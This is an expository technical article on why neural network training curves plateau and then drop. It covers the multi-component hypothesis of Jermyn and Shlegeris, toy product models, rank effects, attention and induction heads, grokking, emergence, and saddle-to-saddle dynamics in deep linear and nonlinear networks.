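# Multi-component learning and S-curves in neural network training

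## S-curves, plateaus and components that must be learned together

In neural network training, an S-curve is a performance curve that stays flat for a long time, rises fast, then levels off. If error is plotted instead, the curve is upside down. S-curves appear in toy models with a handful of parameters and in large language models. They matter because people use scores to judge what a network can do. If a score stays near zero for most of a run and then climbs within a few hundred steps, the network may have learned the ability in those steps, or most of the learning may have happened earlier without raising the score.

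In 2022 Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris proposed an explanation for at least some of these curves. Certain tasks need several parts of a network to be right at once. Improving any one part barely helps while the others are wrong, so training does little to improve it.

### How training moves a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which usually start at small random values. Each training step runs a batch of examples through the network and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes on its own. Gradient descent then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by a small amount proportional to that rate. Training repeats this whole process many thousands of times.

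Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how a small change to it would affect the loss, with all other parameters held at their current values. A parameter whose gradient is close to zero therefore hardly moves, even if it is far from the value it will eventually need.

Researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they can study how it changed. They also repeat the run with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the initial parameters, to see how much of a curve's shape is due to chance.

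Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reserve "learning curve" for performance on unseen data plotted against the number of training examples, and call a plot against training steps a "training curve". Much of the neural network literature uses "learning curve" for both. The S-curves that Jermyn and Shlegeris try to explain are training curves, which follow a single network over the course of training.

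### Attention heads and the induction circuit

Their main example of a part that works only as a whole is the attention head, a building block of the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the sequence. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and it does so with four matrices: query, key, value and output. In the simplified form that Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, use for their main experiments, the output of a head at position i is

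O · Σⱼ (hⱼᵀ Kᵀ Q hᵢ) · V hⱼ

where hⱼ is the vector at position j and the sum runs over all positions up to i. The bracket is a single number, the weight with which position i reads from position j. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K produce these weights, and the full set of them is the attention pattern. The value matrix V and the output matrix O determine what the head carries over from the positions it reads. (Standard heads also pass the weights through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one.)

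All four attention matrices (Q, K, V and O) multiply one another, so the loss doesn't improve if the attention pattern selects the wrong words or if V and O turn the selected information into noise, even when the other part is perfect.

Attention heads can depend on each other in the same way. The best-known case is the induction circuit, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes as a pair of heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about the preceding token into each position. The later head can then find a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copy the token at that position. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the circuit raises the probability of "sat". It works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never appeared together in training, so it is a small algorithm rather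 than a table of common phrases. The later head has nothing to match against until the earlier head has copied this information. Training does not reinforce the earlier head for its role in the circuit until the later head uses its output, though the earlier head may be useful in other ways before then.

### The hypothesis

A component is a part of a network that can be right or wrong separately from the others, such as a vector, a matrix, a head or one step of a circuit. When a task depends on a single component, or on several that each contribute a separate term to the loss, every component has a useful gradient from the first step. A multi-component task is one where the loss is low only when several components are near their right values together. Each component's gradient is weak while the others are wrong and strengthens as they improve. The component then improves faster, which strengthens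 the gradients of the others.

Two small examples show the size of the effect. In the first, a single parameter x should equal 1, the loss is ½(1 − x)², and x starts at 0.01. The gradient has size 1 − x = 0.99. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves x from 0.01 to 0.109 and lowers the loss from 0.490 to 0.397.

Now take two parameters x and y whose product should equal 1, with loss ½(1 − xy)², and start both at 0.01. The gradient on x has size (1 − xy) · y. The error, 1 − xy, is about 0.9999, but y is only 0.01, so the gradient is about 0.01. The same holds for y. After one step of the same kind, both parameters are about 0.011 and the loss has fallen by roughly 0.00002. In the one-parameter case, the loss fell more than four thousand times as much, even though the initial error was about the same.

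Suppose instead that y is already at its final value of 1 while x is still at 0.01. The gradient on x is then 0.99, the same as if there were no y. So when x learns slowly, it is because y is still wrong, not because of anything about x itself.

The gradient shrinks further with more factors. With four factors, each at 0.01, and a target product of 1, the gradient on any one is the product of the other three, about one millionth. An attention head has four matrices rather than four numbers, and a real network can lower its loss in other ways. Still, this arithmetic shows why Jermyn and Shlegeris expected the plateau to lengthen as the number of components grows.

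For matrices, the hypothesis also involves rank, the number of independent directions a matrix uses. If the target lies along one direction in a hundred-dimensional space, a random starting vector is almost at right angles to it, which is the many-dimensional version of starting at 0.01. If the target uses all hundred directions and the network has a hundred random vectors, those vectors together already span the space, and each has a substantial gradient from the start. Jermyn and Shlegeris therefore expected long plateaus for low-rank targets and none at full rank.

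If this account is right, the correct part of each component grows throughout the plateau. At first it is too small to affect the loss, which drops suddenly when that part becomes large enough to matter. We cannot tell from the loss curve alone whether this is happening inside the network, because a network that made no progress until a lucky step would produce much the same curve.

### Four things people call sudden

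The hypothesis is about one network improving at a task over time. The literature describes at least four different situations in terms of jumps, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

Abrupt learning is a sudden drop in the training loss after a plateau. Gopalani and Hu study it in small transformers on tasks such as adding neighbouring numbers in a list. They draw a fresh batch of examples at every step from a practically endless supply, so the network has nothing to memorise and its training loss is essentially its loss on new examples. The network can already have learned part of the task when it reaches the plateau. In the adding task, the first output is a copy of the first input, and the network gets it right early on but then stalls on the rest. Of the four situations, this one fits the 2022 hypothesis most directly.

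Grokking needs a fixed set of training examples. The network fits those examples early but does badly on unseen ones until much later. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines grokking as test accuracy passing a chosen threshold long after training accuracy passes the same threshold. A standard example is addition modulo a prime p. The network trains on some of the p² possible sums, and it can fit these either by memorizing each one or by learning the rule.

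During the long wait, the training loss is already near zero, so gradients are small at least partly because the network already fits its training examples. In the two-parameter example above, they were small even though the network had failed. Coupled components might still explain why the rule takes so long to form, but they do not by themselves explain why a network leaves a solution that already fits. Zhao warns against calling every late improvement in a validation curve "grokking", and points out that moving the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 can change the reported delay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and doing well on test data as separate events, and notes that the gaps between them can have different causes even when the curves look similar.

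The other two situations are both called emergence. In emergence with training time, a network lacks a capability at early checkpoints and has it at later ones. This differs from abrupt learning in what one measures. A language model's loss is an average over all its training text, so a particular skill can appear quickly while the total loss barely changes. When induction heads form, the model's ability to use earlier text improves sharply, but Olsson and colleagues find only a bump in the overall training loss.

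When emergence is measured against model size, each point on the curve is a different network. Under the usual definition, which Jason Wei and colleagues gave in 2022 and *Emergence* (2025) quotes, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Wei and colleagues count the amount of computation and the size of the training set as scale, along with the number of parameters, so even this definition mixes several axes. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) use "emergence" for the sudden appearance of an ability as training time, data or model size increases. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) records another use, which involves no jump, for abilities that nobody explicitly trained the model to have.

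A plot of trained networks by size doesn't show how each network changed during training, so it cannot directly show the mechanism that Jermyn and Shlegeris describe. That mechanism could still explain a jump with size if the larger networks had passed a plateau that the smaller ones were still on when their training ended. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) argues along these lines that emergent abilities are best understood as transitions during training, and best tracked by the loss a model has reached rather than its size. This seems plausible, but confirming it requires checkpoints from the individual runs. It also assumes that the jump is real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues that some jumps with size result from using an all-or-nothing score and disappear under a smoother one.

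### Why "phase transition" is a loose term here

Papers on all four phenomena use the term "phase transition", which in physics describes changes such as the freezing of water. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a true phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite system, measurable quantities normally vary smoothly with whatever is being adjusted, however steep the curve looks. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same standard condition. A single training run of a finite network involves no such limit, so a steep stretch in its loss curve does not meet the strict definition.

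A network's loss plays a role like energy in physics, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that the likeness is not strict, since the loss depends on the data and can shift as the training procedure changes. Networks in training are also far from thermal equilibrium, the settled state that the classical theory of phase transitions assumes. For that reason, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cautions that the term is a metaphor for a qualitative change of regime.

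The strict sense of "phase transition" does have uses. Lavie and colleagues derive such a transition for a one-layer attention network that learns to copy the previous token, by letting the relevant quantities go to infinity. They vary the amount of training data, not the training time. They add that even knowing precisely how long a change takes cannot distinguish a true transition from a fast but smooth crossover. Zhao keeps the term for finite networks, but says that whoever claims a transition should name a measurable quantity that separates the two regimes and has some connection to the mechanism, so that the evidence does not just repeat the test score. Most of the literature uses the term less carefully, to mean a sudden change during training, which may still pass through intermediate states.

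### The two questions left open

Jermyn and Shlegeris ended their post with two questions, one of which was whether there are S-curves that cannot be thought of as learning a multi-component task. If there are, a plateau followed by a drop does not prove that the components depended on one another. The wording makes the question hard to answer, because a deep network multiplies matrices in almost everything it does, and with a little ingenuity one can describe nearly any task as having several components. An answer needs some independent way to tell whether those components caused the plateau.

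They also asked whether any low-rank multi-component tasks do not produce S-curves. A clear example would show that low rank and coupling together are not enough to cause a plateau, and that something else, perhaps the starting values or how the task's signal reaches each component, determines whether one appears.

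## Toy models in which the answer is a product of components

A toy model is a learning problem small enough to solve on paper or simulate in seconds. We know exactly which components it needs and can check at any moment how close each one is to its target. Jermyn and Shlegeris based their case for the multi-component hypothesis almost entirely on toy models. The easiest one to start with has no vectors or matrices, only a few numbers that must multiply to 1.

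### Numbers that must multiply to 1

Suppose N parameters all start at the same small value w. Their product is m = w^N, the target for m is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − m)². Since the parameters also play identical roles, their gradients are equal and they stay equal, so we only need to track w.

The mathematics is simplest under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with steps so small that time runs continuously. One unit of time corresponds to ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1, or a hundred steps at 0.01. Each parameter changes at the rate

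dw/dt = w^(N−1) · (1 − m)

where 1 − m is the remaining error and w^(N−1) is the product of the other parameters. A small change in w changes m by N · w^(N−1) times as much, so the product changes at the rate

dm/dt = N · w^(2N−2) · (1 − m) = N · m^(2−2/N) · (1 − m)

This equation predates the 2022 post. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derived it for deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no non-linear functions between them. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) studied the same equation, up to a rescaling of time, in a toy model much like this one.

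With one parameter, the equation is dm/dt = 1 − m. Its solution is m = 1 − (1 − m₀)e^(−t), where m₀ is the starting value. The error shrinks by the same fraction in every unit of time. Improvement is fastest at the beginning, so there is no initial plateau.

With two parameters, the equation for m becomes the logistic equation, dm/dt = 2m(1 − m), whose solution is m = 1/(1 + (1/m₀ − 1)e^(−2t)). While m is small, it grows in proportion to its own size, which is exponential growth. As m approaches 1, the factor 1 − m slows the growth, so the plot of m against time is an S-curve.

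With three or more parameters, the start is slower still, because even the percentage growth of m is close to zero while m is small. The table gives the time m takes to reach 0.5, first with every parameter starting at 0.01, then with the product starting at 0.01.

| N | dm/dt | Product when w = 0.01 | Time to m = 0.5 from w = 0.01 | Time to m = 0.5 from m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − m | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
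| 2 | 2m(1 − m) | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3m^(4/3)(1 − m) | 0.000001 | 99 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 4m^(3/2)(1 − m) | 0.00000001 | 5,000 | 4.7 |

More components lengthen the wait, as Jermyn and Shlegeris expected. But most of the increase from 4.6 to 5,000 comes from the starting point, because the product of four small numbers is much further below the target than the product of two. If all four parameters start at 0.5 instead of 0.01, the time to reach m = 0.5 falls from 5,000 units to about 1.6. The length of a plateau therefore depends on the starting values as well as the number of components.

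The long four-parameter run shows that a loss curve can be misleading. The product stays below 0.01 for the first 4,995 of the 5,000 time units, while the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. The product then climbs from 0.01 to 0.5 in less than five units and reaches 0.99 just over one unit later.

The parameters improve during the flat stretch, but with four of them most of the improvement comes late. Halfway through the stretch, w has risen only from 0.010 to 0.014, and it doesn't reach 0.1 until 99% of the time has passed. With two parameters, w grows at a constant percentage rate and reaches 0.1 by the halfway point. Measuring the components directly would therefore give a good early signal with two parameters but a much poorer one with four.

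### Two vectors and a rank-1 target

The main example in the 2022 post uses vectors, which can be wrong in direction as well as in size. The target is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ, for two fixed vectors a and b. A matrix of this form, called an outer product, has rank 1. The model has two vectors of its own, x and y, and tries to match the target with their outer product. The loss is

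L = ½ Σᵢⱼ (aᵢbⱼ − xᵢyⱼ)²

and gradient flow gives

dx/dt = (b · y) a − |y|² x

dy/dt = (a · x) b − |x|² y

b · y measures how far y points along b, and |y|² is the squared length of y. The first term in the equation for x adds some of the correct vector a, in proportion to how right y already is. The second term shrinks x at a rate that depends on the length of y. Neel Nanda, who had studied grokking on modular addition, restated the algebra in roughly these terms in a comment on the post, and said he thought the mechanism explained a lot of what he had seen in his own work.

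In 100 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about a tenth of its length along any chosen direction. So x starts out mostly wrong, and so does y. Call the part of x along a its correct part, with length p, and the part of y along b its correct part, with length q. The wrong parts are at right angles to the targets, so the first terms never feed them and they can only decay. Once they are gone, the two equations reduce to

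dp/dt = q(s − pq) and dq/dt = p(s − pq), with s = |a||b|

This is the two-number problem with s as the target instead of 1. Using vectors adds an opening stage in which the random starting guess fades.

The loss therefore goes through four stages. It first falls, because the wrong parts of x and y decay and the model stops making large random errors. It then stalls, because both vectors are short, the model outputs nearly a matrix of zeros, and the correct parts are still too small to matter. Meanwhile, p and q increase each other, and the loss drops quickly when their product becomes comparable to s. Finally, the loss levels off as the error approaches zero. Jermyn and Shlegeris saw this sequence in their simulations, where the vectors first shrank and then lengthened again as they aligned with the targets.

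The plateau corresponds to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction would still lower the loss. The saddle point is at x = y = 0, where both gradients vanish because each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter's value. Training passes close to this point and takes a long time to move away from it.

The first fall in the loss has almost nothing to do with learning the target, since a model that output zeros from the start would already have a loss as low as the one reached after the fall. The correct parts do most of their relative growth during the plateau, when the loss barely changes, and this growth helps lower the loss later.

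### Higher ranks

Jermyn and Shlegeris next made the target a sum of k outer products and gave the model k pairs of vectors to match it. At low rank, the loss curves looked like the rank-1 case. With 100-dimensional vectors and rank 10, the same stages appeared, but the plateau was longer. At rank 100, which is full rank, the plateau vanished. The loss fell exponentially at first, as the starting guess decayed, and then declined slowly as a power law, with no second drop.

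To see why, put the model's vectors side by side as the columns of two matrices X and Y, and write A for the target matrix. The equation for X is

dX/dt = AY − X(YᵀY)

The second term again only causes decay, because YᵀY has no negative eigenvalues. The model learns about the target through AY. Multiplying by a rank-1 A discards nearly all of a random Y, but a full-rank A acts on every direction, so with a full-rank A, AY is substantial from the first step.

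At full rank, many different sets of 100 vectors produce the same matrix, so the final vectors in the rank-100 runs were not parallel to the target vectors. The post gives two further reasons for a shorter plateau at higher rank. Each target vector has more learned vectors that might start near it by chance, and different vectors are learned at different speeds, which makes the drop more gradual.

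These arguments suggest that the plateau should shorten steadily as the rank increases, but the rank-10 plateau was longer than the low-rank ones. The post compares individual curves and does not measure plateau lengths over many seeds, so it gives better evidence for the difference between the lowest and highest ranks than for the trend between them.

Even at full rank, learning can be delayed if all the vectors start out tiny, because the signal AY is proportional to Y. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 32 hidden units on 32 input patterns from very small starting weights, and each direction they plotted followed its own S-curve. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) similarly reports three separate plateaus for a target with strengths 10, 5 and 1, where the product of matrices is close to the best approximation of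 rank 1, then rank 2, then rank 3. In a five-layer example, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) finds that a network with a small start learns one direction at a time, from the strongest to the weakest, while one with a large start shows no such order. The full-rank runs in the 2022 post had no plateau because their vectors covered every direction and were also large enough to give a signal.

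### A model of an attention head

The last model in the post is closest to the hypothesis's main example. Jermyn and Shlegeris combine the head's four matrices as

H = (AB) ⊗ (CD)

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. One pair plays the part of the query and key matrices, the other that of value and output. The model has its own four matrices, Â, B̂, Ĉ and D̂, and the loss is the squared distance between its H and the target.

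This is very different from how a real head learns. The model uses no softmax and no text, and the loss compares the head's matrices directly with a known answer, which never happens in practice. Jermyn and Shlegeris call the loss totally artificial. They chose it because it becomes low only if all four matrices are close to their targets, which is the property they wanted to study.

Write P = AB and R = CD for the two target products, and P̂ and R̂ for the model's versions. The loss is then

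L = |P|²|R|² + |P̂|²|R̂|² − 2⟨P, P̂⟩⟨R, R̂⟩

where ⟨P, P̂⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results, an operation that matrix notation writes as a trace. It measures how far P̂ overlaps with its target. The equation for one of the four matrices is

dÂ/dt = 2⟨R, R̂⟩ PB̂ᵀ − 2|R̂|² P̂B̂ᵀ

The first term carries the signal towards the target, multiplied by the overlap of the *other* pair, and the second is the familiar decay. At a random start that overlap is close to zero, so Â mostly decays.

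The new difficulty is that the overlap can be negative. In the rank-1 case, x and y could also start with correct parts of opposite sign, but here the wrong sign in one pair reverses the signal to two whole matrices. If ⟨R, R̂⟩ is negative, gradient descent pushes P̂ away from P. This is harmless when ⟨P, P̂⟩ is also negative, because both products then grow towards the negatives of their targets and the minus signs cancel in H. If the overlaps have opposite signs, each drives the other towards zero, and fast growth cannot begin until one of them has changed sign.

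Jermyn and Shlegeris argue that this should delay learning without preventing it, because the problem has many equivalent solutions and one of them is probably nearby. Their simulation with rank-2 matrices showed a plateau followed by a sudden drop. *Focus and Dilution* (2026), a later theoretical paper on attention, finds a related delay without the artificial loss. When all weights start small, the query and key matrices stay tiny throughout the first stage of training, while other weights already take on a rank-1 structure. The query and key matrices lag because the part of their gradient that would make them grow exponentially from the start is zero.

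### Experiments in the comments

Several readers tested variations of the models, and Jermyn tested more himself. These tests were informal, usually a plot or two posted in a discussion, but some of them change the conclusions.

All the models above use squared error, while language models train on cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability. Nanda doubted that the decay of the starting guess would carry over. When Jermyn tried cross-entropy with a rank-2 target, he saw two plateaus instead of one. With a rank-10 target, he had trouble getting the model to find the zero-loss solution. With a full-rank target, the results looked much as they had with squared error. So the S-shape does not depend on squared error, though the number of stages may.

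Lawrence Chan, another commenter, tested weight decay, a common training technique that pulls every parameter towards zero at each step. Over ten seeds, it prolonged the opening phase of exponential decay. Jermyn had expected weight decay to make the starting guess fade faster, and to leave the final solution slightly off target because the pull towards zero never stops.

The rank argument fits worst with the results from Adam, an optimiser that is standard in language model training. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients have been, so a parameter with a tiny gradient can still take a normal step. With Adam, low-rank targets gave much the same curves as before, but at rank 100 the plateau returned in every example Jermyn tried. He said that Adam broke his theoretical intuition. Chan tested a version of Adam with weight decay at rank 1 and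 found only that learning sped up.

The four-number problem helps to explain why the S-curve remains at low rank under Adam. Adam moves each parameter at a roughly steady pace, however weak its gradient, so the wait of 5,000 units should disappear. But when all four parameters are halfway to 1, their product is still only about 0.06, so the loss stays fairly flat and then falls steeply even though no parameter was stuck. Coupled components therefore flatten the curve both by weakening one another's gradients, which Adam largely compensates for, and by keeping their product low until all of them are nearly right, which Adam cannot change.

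This does not explain the returning plateau at full rank. Chan had noticed a bump in the plots, where the overlap between a learned vector and a target rises and then falls back. Jermyn guessed that this happens when two learned vectors start growing towards the same target and one then has to turn towards another. He showed a rank-4 run in which this happened, and he never saw bumps at rank 1, where there is no competition for targets. If Adam makes the vectors learn at more similar speeds, it could make this competition more common.

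A commenter warned against reading much into single runs, since the number of bumps probably varies a good deal with the seed. Jermyn replied that he had seen more bumps with Adam over several random starts, but said he had only tried a few times and had not done a quantitative study. Chan also doubted that competition explained the bumps in Nanda's modular addition networks, where they appear in every frequency the network uses. The explanation remains a guess, but the observation shows that "full rank means no plateau" holds for plain gradient descent from a start of ordinary size and may fail under the optimiser that people actually use.

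### How far the toy models reach

The models show that coupling is sufficient to produce an S-curve under gradient descent when a task's answer is a product of components that start small. No lucky step or change in the data is needed. S-curves in real networks may still have a different cause. Jermyn and Shlegeris built the product into their models, so their results don't show how often trained networks face such a problem.

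The models make a sharper prediction about how the wait depends on the starting size. If every parameter starts ten times smaller, the wait grows by a fixed 2.3 units with two components, becomes about ten times longer with three, and becomes about a hundred times longer with four.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove a law of this kind for networks with smooth non-linear functions between their layers. They start the first r layers at a small scale ε and the remaining layers at an ordinary scale. As ε shrinks, the time to leave the first plateau does not grow when r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) when r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) when r ≥ 3. These are the growth rates of the number problem with N = r. In simulations with r from 1 to 6, they fitted one constant for each r at a single starting scale, and the law then closely predicted the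 escape times at the other scales. This is good evidence that the arithmetic of the number problem also applies to networks with many parameters and non-linear layers, at least when the early layers are deliberately made small and the target has some linear relation to the inputs.

A model of the induction circuit provides similar support. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer with two attention layers. The transformer reads a list of labelled items, followed by one of those items again, and has to give that item's label. The paper proves that, with weights starting at zero and suitably symmetric data, 19 numbers describe the entire course of training, however large the model. In the experiments, only three of the 19 become large, and the loss drops as they rise. One makes each label attend to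 the item before it, another makes the repeated item attend to the matching label, and the third copies that label to the output.

Muşat and colleagues then trained the three numbers with the other sixteen removed, and the circuit formed in almost the same way, if anything slightly sooner. So a transformer's learning can reduce to a few interacting numbers. Unlike the equal parameters above, these three always emerge in a fixed order. The setting is also artificial. The data are random vectors, each layer's query and key are merged into one matrix, and there are no value matrices.

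Other researchers have used small product models for different purposes, which gives some reason to trust them as simplifications. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) reduces a network to a single number raised to a power, and this model reproduces how the workable learning rates scale in trained networks. However, a model can do that without explaining any particular plateau. Nam and colleagues use a related model with many skills, and *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) extends the 2022 model to three vectors to guide experiments on a small transformer.

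### Low-rank tasks without an S-curve

Jermyn and Shlegeris asked whether any low-rank multi-component tasks do not produce S-curves. Their equations imply that some do not, if the starting point can be chosen. In the number problem with four parameters, the loss falls fastest when the product is about 0.43, which means that each parameter is about 0.81. If all four start above that value, the loss falls fastest at the first step and ever more slowly afterwards. The curve then has no flat stretch, even though the task still has four coupled components. The rank-1 problem behaves the same way if y starts at its correct value b and stays there.

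Rawal and DeWeese show that if a single layer starts small and the others do not, the escape time stays bounded however small that layer is. The other layers do not have to start near their final values, as the earlier examples might suggest. They only have to pass the signal on without weakening it much. The networks in this result have a single output, so the linear part of what they must learn first has rank 1, and the task is low-rank in the relevant sense. The theorem covers only the first departure from the plateau, and such a network could still stall later.

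The question as worded is about low rank, so the full-rank runs do not answer it. They do show that training from a random start on a task with coupled components can proceed without a plateau.

The learning curve also depends on how the network divides a computation among its weight matrices. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies attention without softmax in two versions, one with the key and query weights merged into a single matrix and one with two separate matrices. Whether the network acquires its ability abruptly or through progressive improvements depends on the version. Predicting the curve for a task therefore requires knowing this division, the initial size of the matrices and the optimiser, as well as the number of components in the task.

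## What theory says about plateaus and their other causes

The toy models plateau because gradient descent starts close to a saddle point. Much of the mathematics of these saddle points is older than the 2022 post, and researchers have since extended parts of it to convolutional networks and attention. The results give precise plateau lengths, though mostly for networks with very small initial weights. Some also describe S-curves in tasks with no coupled components, which helps with one of the questions Jermyn and Shlegeris left open.

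### Why a third factor lengthens the wait so much

In the earlier number problem, N parameters must multiply to 1. While the parameters are all near zero, the loss ½(1 − m)² is almost exactly ½ − m, where m is their product. With two parameters, this is ½ − xy, a surface shaped like a mountain pass. From the origin, it slopes down when x and y move in the same direction and up when they move in opposite directions.

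The slope steepens in proportion to the distance from the centre, so if both parameters equal w, then dw/dt = w. This means w doubles about every 0.7 units of time, and the time it takes to grow from a starting size ε to an ordinary size is proportional to log(1/ε).

With three parameters, the surface near zero is ½ − xyz. Both the gradient and the curvature in every direction vanish at the centre, so the surface is far flatter there than at an ordinary saddle point. If the parameters share a value w, then dw/dt = w². The first doubling, from ε to 2ε, takes 1/(2ε) units of time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, for a total of about 1/ε. For N > 2 parameters, the total is about 1/((N − 2)ε^(N−2)). The first doubling takes half of the total time with three parameters and three quarters with four. Rawal and DeWeese point out that an analysis based on curvature can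 miss this delay, because there may be no downward curvature.

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which has a kink at zero, so no smooth surface approximates the loss there. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, avoid this problem with a scaling argument. Multiplying every weight in an L-layer ReLU network by λ multiplies its output by λ^L. They treat the weights as one vector and track its direction and length separately. The direction settles while the weights are still tiny. The length then grows at a rate proportional to its (L − 1)th power, which is the law of the number problem with N = L. The wait is therefore logarithmic for two layers and follows a power law for three or more.

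### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network can represent only functions that a single matrix can compute, but its extra layers change how it learns.

Saxe and colleagues solved this case for inputs that are uncorrelated with one another. All the information in the data is then in the input-output correlation matrix, whose entries give the average product of each output with each input. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. A pattern's singular value s measures its strength in the data. In a table of living things and their properties, for instance, the pattern that separates animals from plants involves every item and has a larger singular value than the one that separates birds from fish.

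If the layers start out small and suitably aligned, the patterns do not interact. In a two-layer network, the strength a with which the network reproduces a pattern follows the logistic equation of the two-number problem, with s in place of 1:

da/dt = 2a(s − a), so a(t) = s/(1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where a₀ is the starting strength. This is an S-curve for every pattern. The halfway point comes at about log(s/a₀)/(2s), so strong patterns come first.

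Suppose the singular values are 4, 2 and 1, and each pattern starts at a strength of one millionth. The patterns' strengths reach half of these values after 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9 units of time. The rise from 10% to 90% takes only 0.5, 1.1 and 2.2 units, so the loss falls in three drops with flat stretches between them. If the patterns start a thousand times stronger, they reach the halfway points after 1.0, 1.9 and 3.5 units. Each drop lasts as long as before, so the drops overlap and the flat stretches almost disappear.

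The coupling here is between layers. Both layers have to carry each pattern, so each pattern is a separate two-component problem, and the total loss is the sum of many such problems. Nam and colleagues note that Saxe and colleagues saw similar curves in nonlinear networks. As practical support for the simplification, *Neural networks* (2023) notes that training settings derived for deep linear networks also work well for nonlinear ones.

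The steps in the total loss disappear when there are enough patterns. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, let the size of the network and the number of patterns grow together. At any time in the learning phase, the network has recovered every singular value above a continuously falling threshold. The loss curve becomes smooth even though the network still learns each pattern late and quickly. A smooth overall loss therefore doesn't show that the individual abilities behind it improved smoothly.

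Martin and colleagues also separate the direction of a pattern from its strength. The network's directions align with those in the data within a time that does not depend on the size of the initial weights. The loss starts to fall only after a time proportional to the logarithm of one over that size. In between, the network has the right directions, but their strengths are still too small to lower the loss. The proof covers two-layer linear networks with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and a special initialization in which one weight matrix is zero and the other has perpendicular columns of equal length.

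### From one saddle to the next

After the first drop in the example above, the network reproduces the strongest pattern and almost nothing else. The gradient is nearly zero again because the other patterns are still very weak in the network. Training has moved from the saddle point at zero to a second one, where the process repeats. This is usually called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) give a single explanation of plateaus for several kinds of network. They describe a layer as a sum of units, which can be hidden neurons, attention heads or convolutional kernels (small filters that the network applies across an image).

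Suppose a network with one attention head has trained until its gradient is zero. A network with five heads can compute the same function, for example by setting the other four heads to zero or by splitting the first head's output between identical copies. Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove that some of these five-head solutions also have zero gradient. The best solutions with one head, two heads and so on therefore correspond to points where the larger network's training can stall. Under mild conditions these points are saddle points, because using another head would lower the loss.

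Certain paths lead from each of these saddle points to the next. Two units with exactly equal weights receive equal gradients and stay equal, so a network on such a path behaves like a narrower one. It eventually reaches the best solution available at that width, which is the next saddle point.

A randomly initialized network gets near these paths only if a few directions or units grow much faster than the rest. For units whose output is linear in their incoming weights, this difference in growth comes from the data. The pattern with the largest singular value s₁ grows as e^(s₁t), and the next grows as e^(s₂t). If the initial weights have size ε, then when the strongest pattern reaches a size of about 1, the next is still only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). With ε = 0.0001 and s₂ half of s₁, that is 0.01, and the network effectively has one unit. With s₂ at 90% of s₁, it is about 0.4, and the two patterns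 emerge almost together. If all the singular values are equal, the patterns do not emerge in stages.

Linear attention, which omits the softmax function, is quadratic in the weights inside each head, and the order in which heads grow depends on their initial weights. A head's growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of its size. If one head starts 10% larger than another, it reaches full size when the smaller has grown only about elevenfold, which may still be tiny. Under exponential growth, the larger head would stay 10% larger. The heads therefore reach full size one at a time, even when nothing in the data distinguishes them.

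The theorems about stalling points and connecting paths hold for any layer of this form, including attention with softmax. The explanation of why training follows those paths covers two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units, and Zhang, Saxe and Latham call part of it heuristic. Their simulations show the same staged curves in ReLU networks.

### What holds for nonlinear networks

For deeper nonlinear networks, the proofs mostly cover how the weights first move away from zero. In Rawal and DeWeese's law, the escape time is also proportional to 1/Γ, where Γ is the size of the average of yx, the answer times the input. The escape therefore takes proportionally longer when the linear relation between input and answer is weaker. Rawal and DeWeese also show that a network with a single output leaves the first saddle point once, even when the target has several nonlinear features. The features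 grow together in fixed proportions, so the network can learn several components in a single drop in the loss.

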